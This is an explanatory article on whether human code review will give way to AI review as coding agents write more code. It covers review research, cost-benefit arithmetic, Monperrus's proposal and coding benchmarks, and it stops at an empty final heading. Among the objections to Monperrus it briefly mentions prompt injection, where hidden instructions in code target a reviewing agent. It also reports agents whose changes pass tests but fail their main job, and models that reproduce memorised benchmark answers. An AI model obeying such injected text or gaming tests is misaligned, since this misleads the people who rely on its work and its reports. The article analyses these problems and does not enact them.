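# Will people stop reviewing code as AI writes more of it, and what could replace them?

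## What code review is and what it catches

In code review, someone other than the author of a change to a program reads and approves it before it enters the version that the whole team shares. This is normal practice in software companies and in large open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. For decades people both wrote and reviewed the code. Now coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code in a loop until they finish a task, write whole changes on their own. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most changes as well. What would be lost depends on what human review achieved, which researchers were measuring, with mixed results, long before language models could program.

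### From edit to release

Programmers do not edit the program that users are running. They work on a private copy and then submit a change, a proposed edit that colleagues see as a list of lines removed and lines added. GitHub, the code-hosting site, calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, followed the route of such changes at Google. The author first looks the change over next to the results of static analysis, meaning automatic inspection of the code without running it, and sends it to one or more colleagues. Automatic tests run the code on prepared inputs and compare what comes out with what should. If a test fails, the change cannot go in unless the developer explicitly overrides the check. A colleague, the reviewer, attaches comments to particular lines, the author answers or revises, and the exchange goes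 on until the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The author can then merge it, that is, make it part of the shared version. (Meta's word is "land".)

Some teams let software do the last step, merging the change. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes Gerrit, a review tool in which a team can require, for example, one favourable score from a reviewer and one from a verifier. The verifier can be a person or a program that runs the tests. Once a change has both scores, Gerrit merges it automatically.

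A merged change reaches users with the next release, which may come within the hour or months later. If it then misbehaves, the team can revert it by merging a second change that undoes the first. Reverting fixes a misplaced button but doesn't restore deleted data. A fault that reaches users is called an escaped defect. The whole process is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that the software does what it should and nothing harmful. An approval adds to assurance only if the reviewer examined the change. Approving a change without examining it is called rubber-stamping, and in a review tool's records it can look the same as a careful review that found nothing.

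### From inspections to light review

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal procedure for reading code at IBM. The team had about four people: the program's designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They first studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them paraphrased the logic aloud, branch by branch, while the others looked for errors. They were to leave repairs until after the meeting. For operating-system code, Fagan planned on covering about 150 lines an hour in the meeting, and he limited meetings to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. A full cycle, from the first briefing to the check on the repairs, took four people a combined 90 to 100 hours.

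Fagan's best result came from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82 percent of all the errors found. In a systems-programming project, the share was about two thirds. These are single cases reported by the method's inventor, and the totals exclude errors that nobody noticed. But Fagan did count errors that the inspections missed and later testing found, while most later studies count only what reviewers wrote.

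Few organisations could keep up the meetings. Open-source projects, with contributors scattered around the world, sent proposed changes to mailing lists instead. Companies and open-source projects later moved to tools that let people comment when they have time. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, whereas earlier research on other companies and projects had found that two was usual. The median time from start to approval was under four hours, and more than 80 percent of changes needed at most one round of revision. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing each other's code.

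### What people want from it

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is the most detailed study of why people review code. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers review code, interviewed them, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 44 percent ranked finding defects first, and 39 percent ranked first improving the code in ways that don't affect correctness, such as making names clearer, keeping the style consistent and removing dead code.

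Fewer than one in ten put spreading knowledge or the team's awareness of changes to its system first, yet all but one of the people interviewed brought up learning without being asked. Managers also wanted to ensure that nobody could change the product in secret. Google had different priorities from the start. One of its first employees, who introduced review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Review also meant that at least two people knew each piece of code, which is no longer true once nobody reads it.

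### What reviewers find

To compare these motives with the results, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen discussions in Microsoft's review tool. Code improvements made up 29 percent of the comments. Finding defects was the leading motive for review, but defects made up 14 percent, less than questions and answers about what the change was for. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about logic errors, mostly simple ones such as an overlooked corner case, and 5 were about security. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same code.

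Other counts are similar. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 defects from 32 industrial and student reviews and found that 75 percent made the software harder to understand or modify but didn't affect its visible behavior. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that about 15 percent of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect and at least half dealt with long-term maintainability.

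The figures don't fully support that last title. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments that concern defects is not the share of defects that reviewers catch. A reviewer who writes twenty comments, three of them about bugs, may have found every bug in the change or three out of thirty. A low rate per change can also add up to a large total. When Sadowski and colleagues asked Google developers about a recent change of theirs, only 2 of 44 said that the comments had found a bug, though all 44 called review valuable. Two answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but Google merged 20,000 changes each workday, and the same rate would come to about 900 bugs a day.

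McIntosh and colleagues examined whether reviewed software ends up with fewer escaped defects. They studied Qt, a framework for building applications, and two imaging toolkits, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of source files), they calculated the share of changes that had been reviewed. They then tested whether that share helped explain the number of defects fixed in the six months after release, controlling for factors such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of authors. It did in two of the four releases they studied. In Qt 5.0, their model predicted at least one such defect in a typical component once the reviewed share fell below 60 percent.

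Fully reviewed components still had defects. By the paper's counts, 222 of the 1,201 fully reviewed components in Qt 5.0 (18 percent) had a defect after release, compared with 23 percent of the other 138 components, but the difference was not statistically significant. What reviewers did seemed to matter more than whether a review took place. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes accepted without discussion had more defects later, in all three releases with enough data to check. The Qt 5.0 model predicted five additional defects where at least 84 percent of the changes had been approved only by the person who wrote them.

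Even this link is uncertain. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reran an extended version of the analysis on the Qt data, then repeated it on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review appeared or disappeared depending on which of several overlapping variables they kept in the model. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62 percent of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61 percent without them. They found that the original pattern probably arose because changes that nobody discusses tend to be in files with a long history of defects, and those files continue to have them.

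Chrome requires a review for every change, and reviewers had looked at 10,003 of 10,163 changes in Qt 5.0. Both datasets therefore contain hardly any unreviewed code, and they compare more attentive review with less attentive review. They cannot show what would happen if people stopped reviewing code, so they are not evidence that review does nothing.

### Size and speed

The advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once comes from a study at Cisco Systems by Smart Bear, which made the review tool used there. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the number of defects found per line dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to a critical reading at mikeconley.ca, the study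 counted as a "defect" any edit that would not have happened without the review, and the defect counts come from only 300 of the reviews. Large changes may also contain fewer faults per line to begin with, since some consist mostly of routine edits.

Smaller changes probably do get more useful reviews. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of comments the code's authors considered useful began to fall at around 20 files per review. But splitting up a large change is not enough by itself. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment with 28 developers, in which reviewers who received a change in separate, coherent parts raised fewer false alarms than those who received it whole, but found no more defects.

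Careful reading is slow. McIntosh and colleagues treated any review faster than 200 lines an hour as hasty, and in one of the two Qt releases they studied, components with more of these hasty reviews had more defects later. At 200 lines an hour, the median Google change takes about seven minutes to review, and a change of 1,000 lines takes five hours, more than the average Google developer spent on review in a week.

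Familiarity with the code also makes a large difference. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors found 33 percent of a reviewer's comments useful the first time the reviewer saw a part of the program, and 67 percent by the third review of the same part. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents rated finding defects as the task that requires the deepest understanding of a change, and 91 percent of them needed longer to review files they did not know. Code authors often give reviewers little help. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers in which only 26 percent said they always wrote a detailed description of the change.

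### A small function with two faults

A three-line program can show what a reviewer might catch. The Python function below splits a bill among n people. It takes the total in whole cents and gives everyone the same share, which is the total divided by n and rounded down. The double slash does both the division and the rounding.

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    share = total // n
    return [share] * n
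```

| Total in cents | People | Each pays | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 333 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | the program crashes | nothing |

The crash is the easier fault to see. Many programmers think of zero whenever they see a division, and corner cases like this dominated the defect comments at Microsoft. Fagan's checklists already prompted inspectors to look for special input values that a program fails to test. But spotting the crash doesn't settle what to do about it. If the screen where people enter the bill never allows zero diners, a reviewer who knows that will let the line pass. If zero can occur, someone has to choose between an error message and an empty list, and a reviewer can't tell from the three lines which is right.

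The lost cent is easier to miss because nothing in the code looks wrong. Rounding down is a normal way to keep amounts in whole cents, and an author who tested the function by splitting 900 cents among three people and 1,000 among four would have seen it work. To spot the fault, a reader has to know that the shares must add up to the bill, which the code doesn't say, and then try a total that doesn't divide evenly. A hurried reviewer might ask for a clearer name than "n" and approve the change. Someone who works on payments would be more likely to remember a time when the accounts didn't balance, and suggest handing out the leftover cents one at a time, so that three people pay 334, 333 and 333.

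## The argument that human review will decline

A forecast that code review will decline can mean several things. Colleagues may review a smaller share of changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures this in open-source AI projects as the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. Colleagues may also keep approving every change but read each one less closely. Or the developer who asked a coding agent for a change may be the only person who reads it. That developer may well spot mistakes in the agent's code but is unlikely to question the request itself, and no second person learns what changed.

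All of this can happen while people spend more time on review. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week and colleagues read 90 of them for 20 minutes each, which takes 30 hours. Later the team merges 1,000 changes a week, and colleagues read 300 of them for 10 minutes each. Review now takes 50 hours, but the share of changes that colleagues read has fallen from 90 to 30 percent, and the other 700 have no reader except perhaps the person who prompted the agent. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) quotes similar figures from Faros AI, which sells products in this market: as teams adopted AI, the median review took 441 percent longer, while merges without any review rose 31 percent.

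### When a review pays for itself

Programmers may review less code as they come to trust coding agents. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He expects an agent to get a routine database query right, and compares it to another team in a large company, whose service he would use without reading its code until something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

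A short calculation shows when such trust is reasonable. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if it escapes, and c the cost of the reviewer's time. The average value of reviewing the change is

p × d × L − c

Suppose that c is $50, d is 0.3 and L is $5,000. Reviewing a change that certainly had a serious fault would save $1,500 on average, so a review is worth its cost only if p is above 50/1,500, or about 3.3 percent.

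| Chance of a serious fault | Loss if it escapes | Average saving | Value after paying the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $150 | $100 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $30 | −$20 |
| 2% | $500,000 | $3,000 | $2,950 |

If agents improve until p falls from 10 to 2 percent, reviewing an ordinary change no longer saves more than it costs. Where a fault would cost $500,000, as it might in a payment system, review still saves money until p drops below one in 3,000.

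Manufacturing has a version of this rule, which Baudin (2017) attributes to the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the fraction that is defective is higher than this ratio, and none otherwise. The ratio omits d, which amounts to assuming that inspectors catch every bad part. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists further conditions, including that there is only one kind of part and that a defective part always makes the final product fail its test. Software changes vary far more than parts do, and many faults pass every test.

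A factory can estimate p from its records of incoming parts, but for a software team, a run of good changes is weaker evidence than it seems. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 3.3 percent, a team needs about 90 changes in a row without a serious fault. To be equally confident that p is below one in 3,000, it needs about 9,000. It must also be sure that it would have noticed any serious faults. Willison worries about the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. L is no easier to estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the checking of AI drafts, leaves whoever deploys the software to work out the cost of an escaped defect.

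Agents may also raise c. Osmani points out that an agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has produced the change, so the reviewer has to work out why the code is as it is. The formula also counts only faults. *Fragments* (2026), a column on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, treats review as a way for people to steer the code and communicate, and warns against thinking of it as a way to catch bugs. Those benefits don't shrink when agents make fewer mistakes, so a team that values them has reason to keep reviewing below the 3.3 percent line.

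### More changes than people can read

Trust gives a team a reason to read less code, but volume may force it to. Willison asks what breaks when a developer goes from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. At McIntosh and colleagues' limit of 200 lines an hour, reviewing 2,000 lines takes ten hours. The consultancy Thoughtworks writes in *The code review is dead... long live the code review* that an agent can generate 500 lines in five seconds, while an engineer needs thirty minutes to review them thoroughly. Even that review speed is five times McIntosh and colleagues' limit. Measured growth has so far been smaller than the tenfold increase Willison describes. *Comprehension Audits* reports that the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent, nearly tripling, between early 2024 and mid-2026.

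The total number of serious faults can rise even as code improves. A hundred changes with a 10 percent fault rate contain about 10 serious faults, and a thousand changes at 2 percent contain about 20. With d at 0.3, reviewers who read all of the first hundred catch 3 faults and let 7 through. If they can read only a hundred of the thousand, chosen at random, they catch fewer than one on average and let more than 19 through. Reading all thousand would cost $50,000 but prevent only $30,000 of losses.

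So at a loss of $5,000 per fault, the cheapest option is to stop reviewing, and users then run into nearly three times as many serious faults as before. The team is better off per change, because reviews and escaped faults together used to cost $400, and now there are only escaped faults, which cost $100. But the people who run into the extra faults may not be the ones who benefit from the extra changes.

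Teams also have some control over how much code they review. Osmani quotes figures from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, but their real productivity is only about 12 percent higher than their own a year earlier. If much of the extra code is worth so little, a team can protect its reviewers by accepting less of it. Osmani suggests accepting only changes that come with a stated purpose and proof that someone ran them.

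### Why reviewers may miss more when faults are rare

The calculations so far keep d at 0.3 while p falls, but research on visual search suggests that d may fall as well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the trials contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare.

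Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from their surroundings about as well, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one, and so more often answered that nothing was there. Inattention contributes as well. After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

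*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that people who supervise machines become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A developer who has their own work to do and a queue of mostly correct changes from an agent is in much the same position. If d drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the fault rate at which a $50 review breaks even rises from 3.3 to 5 percent. A falling p therefore makes review less worthwhile both directly and by lowering d.

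It is uncertain how far this carries over to code, because finding a weapon in an X-ray image is a different task from working out what a function does with an empty list. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and code reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly. The smaller studies tended to report more extreme effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Some direct evidence does exist, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience with them. If reviewers can still spot faults and have only become less ready to object, a team can counter this. In some of Wolfe's experiments, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report the rare ones that followed. A team could do the equivalent by planting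 known faults in the review queue.

### Monperrus's case for stopping now

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that it is already time for people to stop reviewing most code changes. It first claims that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost and higher throughput than people. The paper presents no new experiment, and its main evidence for this claim is SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that users reported in Python projects. In roughly two years, the best systems went from fixing under 2 percent of these problems to fixing over 70 percent. But SWE-bench gives systems a known problem to fix until the tests pass, so it doesn't test whether they can notice unknown problems in someone else's change.

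Monperrus's evidence on reviewing itself comes mostly from studies from 2022 and 2023. The systems they tested were far weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the studies probably understate what agents can do now, but they can't show that agents are good enough to replace people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a more recent controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. This doesn't refute Monperrus's claim, because the study tested AI as an aid to human reviewers, whom Monperrus would remove altogether.

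The claim is weakest for the goals that involve people. Monperrus expects agents to pass on knowledge by writing explanations on request, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversation and need pair programming or mentoring to make up for it. The paper also lists team awareness as a goal agents can meet, but never explains how.

Monperrus's second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Monperrus argues that reviewers rubber-stamp plausible code because they can't see its subtle errors, and that the queue grows as fast as the agents' output. The paper's evidence for rubber-stamping is a 2015 article by Czerwonka and colleagues, published years before coding agents existed. The argument about the queue is stronger, but it only rules out reading every change, and a team can still choose which ones to read.

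The third claim is that the costs of human review now exceed its benefits. The more faults agents catch, the fewer remain for a person to find, so the relevant p is the chance of a serious fault that the tests and AI reviewers have missed. That reasoning is sound, but Monperrus gives no values for p, d or L, so nobody can tell whether the costs already exceed the benefits for most changes. Monperrus also writes that developers spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, citing Sadowski and colleagues, but their figure of 3.2 hours a week is about 8 percent of a 40-hour week.

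Monperrus answers five objections:

- An agent may silently approve a change where an unsure person would have spoken up. Monperrus would require several independent agents to agree and train them to report uncertainty. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), however, even the pooled findings of different models matched only 56.7 percent of the errors planted in the material. People might do no better. But the plan is for a person to step in when an agent reports doubt or a change crosses a set risk threshold, and a confident mistake in a seemingly routine change would trigger neither.
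- An agent may overlook the very kinds of security hole that models like it tend to write. The answer is to use models that specialise in security. That helps only as far as their blind spots differ.
- An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a piece of text inside the code, a trick known as prompt injection. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this and that human reviewers don't have the problem.
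- Judging whether a change fits the long-term design of a system takes human judgment. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate design reviews do this better, and that reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on smaller matters. The studies of review comments bear out the second point. Someone still has to notice when a change departs from the design.
- Agents may miss harm to privacy or fairness, and can't be held accountable. Monperrus would deal with ethics when a team sets requirements and when it monitors the released product. Monitoring finds the harm only after it has begun.

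Humans would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Most of these changes have a large L, which also favours review under the formula. The proposal is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests, and it depends on recognising dangerous changes before anyone has read them.

### The comparison with compilers

Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their source code into processor instructions, which hardly anyone inspects. If agents can translate English into source code, perhaps people can stop inspecting source code too. Haldar defends this view in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* and describes programming in natural language as another large step up in abstraction.

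The title refers to the usual objection that compilers behave largely the same way every time, while a model that receives the same prompt twice will probably write different code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of a request to "add error handling", which might lead to validation checks one time and logging the next. Haldar replies that engineers have always combined unreliable components.

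A better objection is that programming languages have defined meanings and prompts don't. Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that even a perfectly repeatable model would still need checking for this reason. In the bill-splitting function from the previous section, the rules of Python fix what `total // n` computes, and software that computed something else would be wrong. The request "write a function that splits a bill among n people" doesn't specify who pays the leftover cent or what happens when n is zero. Keles makes the same point about a request for a note-taking app, which a huge number of programs would satisfy. The model has to choose among them, and the user may not notice its choices until later.

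Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether repetition would expose gaps in a task's description. They gave three models the same programming tasks repeatedly and compared how the resulting programs behaved. Differences between the programs could warn a developer that the task was vague, but often there were none, because a model misread the task the same way every time. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models kept returning the largest number of any kind, whereas the task's tests expected the largest whole number. Such consistent errors affected about 3, 11 and 32 percent of the tasks in three widely used benchmarks. In the 11 percent benchmark, the rate rose above 50 percent when the researchers used deliberately vague descriptions. No model can reliably infer a decision that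 nobody wrote down, although newer models may ask for clarification more often.

Programmers had to learn to trust compilers too. Tomassetti, in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, recalls the mistrust caused by faults such as a Microsoft compiler's mishandling of variables in loops. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, argues that a compiler's dependability comes from its software community as well as its code. Thousands of programmers use the same compiler and report its faults, while a newly generated program has no users yet. The comparison with compilers is a good argument for leaving code unread once a precise specification or thorough tests define what the program must do, but a prompt alone doesn't define that.

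### What people forecast

Osmani, writing in the same month as Monperrus, calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now", because agents have made code easy to produce while people who can tell whether a change is right are scarce. But Osmani also says that the days when a human read every line are over, and expects people to spot-check most changes and read carefully where a mistake would hurt. Both expect people to read a smaller share of changes, but Monperrus would let agents approve the rest, while Osmani wants a person to be accountable for every merge, since models rarely detect a requirement that nobody wrote down.

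Willison's position shifted within a year. In December 2025, *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* made accountability the human's job. In January 2026, Willison's *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* forecast that within a year it would be undeniable that models write good code, and that within six years nobody would earn a living by typing code. He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" in the security of coding agents within a year, named after the space shuttle lost in 1986, but admitted that he had predicted a major attack every six months and been wrong each time. He made the admission about unread code in May, and in August Willison (2026) wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

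Aviator, a company that sells review tools, predicted that code review would end in 2026, then qualified the forecast in *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*. As of December 2026, people still review code. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, expects human review to fall out of use, like handwritten code, but is unsure when. He now builds software under the rule "I will not read a line of this code", though he concedes that this isn't safe. He still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program himself, and thinks that keeping the requirements accurate will be the next bottleneck.

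Some developers want to keep more than that. *I still care about the code* asks colleagues to imagine being on call for an application and to consider at what point they would be willing to deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. It gives staying on top of the test code as a personal minimum. *PR review when everyone has LLMs*, a developer's post from September 2026, takes the case for leaving code unread seriously but considers it premature, because the code is still the only full account of what a product does.

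## Whether AI-written code is becoming good enough to trust unread

Leaving code unread makes sense only if agents seldom make serious mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewing an ordinary change stopped being worthwhile once the chance of such a mistake fell below 3.3 percent. Coding benchmarks measure how often an agent's code passes a set of tests or, more recently, how well it meets the standards of a project's maintainers, but they don't measure the chance of a serious mistake. Models have improved quickly on both measures. But code that passes its tests may still be insecure, and code that a maintainer accepts today may be hard to work with after a hundred further changes.

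### Passing the tests

For about two years, SWE-bench Verified was the usual test of AI coding ability. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. An agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. Its change must pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

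The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, could not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The tests often require details that the problem description doesn't mention. One test requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for features that the description omits.

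Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The problems come from public projects, which model developers use for training. When OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

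Bad tests lower the score by failing good code, while memorised answers raise it without any skill. Together, these defects left the benchmark little room to measure further progress. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best result at the time. Any higher score would have to come partly from luck or memory, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The research group Epoch AI once put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 percent, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

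OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Only a few months after recommending it, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If 30 percent are broken and the best model fails only about 20 percent, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are probably undeserved. Engineers judged that 9.4 percent of all the tasks were broken mainly because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

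The improvement was probably real, because faulty tests distort the level of a score more than the order of the models. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, and found that 25 of its 98 graded tasks had tests that depended on a name or file path that no agent could have inferred. The parts of the code with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. Yet removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged. A team can therefore use such a benchmark to choose between two agents, but not to work out how often either is wrong.

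*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset. That would make the scores more accurate but wouldn't make the tasks more like a team's own work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that the benchmark consists mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

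### What maintainers would accept

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark (METR, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. In the main analysis, every AI-written change had already passed the benchmark's tests.

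The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the same projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent. METR used this figure as its baseline, so an agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34 percent would have an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers sent back a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, so the outcome of a review depends a good deal on who does it. Strict reviewing doesn't explain the gap between people and agents, though. When METR repeated the analysis and counted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable, about 85 percent of the human changes passed, but the agents still scored roughly half as high as they had on the tests.

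The agents' faults ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the problem at all, and they varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests and failed at its main job. Most of the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Over the whole series, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time.

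The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often a maintainer would reject a late-2026 agent's work. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt each, while human contributors usually get comments and try again. That is a serious limitation for judging agents as colleagues, but it matters less for unread code, which nobody sends back for correction unless an AI reviewer does.

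### FrontierCode

Hiring maintainers to read every change from every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead asked maintainers to write down in advance what they would check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, the maintainer listed criteria and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged.

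Several kinds of check apply the criteria:

- Ordinary tests check that the change works, and the project's own tools check that it builds and follows the formatting rules.
- If the agent wrote tests of its own, the grader runs them on the old, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there would not have caught the bug.
- A language model adjusts the maintainer's tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct solution doesn't fail the way correct fixes did in SWE-bench Verified.
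- Limits on the files and number of lines catch changes that stray beyond the task.
- A language model judges readability and design against the maintainer's written instructions.

Before a task is added, its author tries to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

A change that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that clears them all earns a weighted share of the remaining points, for things like style. An agent's score is therefore lower than the share of its changes a maintainer would merge. For example, an agent that clears the blockers in six of ten tasks and earns 80 percent of the points on those six scores 48 percent.

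In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark. Its model solutions touch 67 percent more files than those in version 1.1, and it has more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers unstated requirements that a competent programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6 percent on version 1.1 to 45.5 percent on version 2.0, while Kimi K3, a cheaper Chinese model, fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. Their version 1.1 scores were fairly close, so a team that relied on them might have thought Kimi K3 nearly as safe.

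Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1 percent on the new version, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 percent (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Paying for more computation did not reliably raise scores. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next-highest setting.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
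|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (about August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |
| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | 13.4% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 29.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The jump from 13.4 to 29.3 percent, which The Decoder reported when Fable 5 came out, is better evidence of progress than anything from SWE-bench Verified. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, so models are less likely to have trained on the answers. But the figures all come from vendors. Cognition sells a coding agent, and Anthropic published its own model's score. Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

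It is also unclear how well people would do on this benchmark. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks repeatedly found cases that the original changes had overlooked. Some of the code that human reviewers approved might well fail a blocker. The top score of 49.1 percent shows that the best agents often fall short of a careful maintainer's standard, but not that their code is worse than the average reviewed change.

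### Security and upkeep

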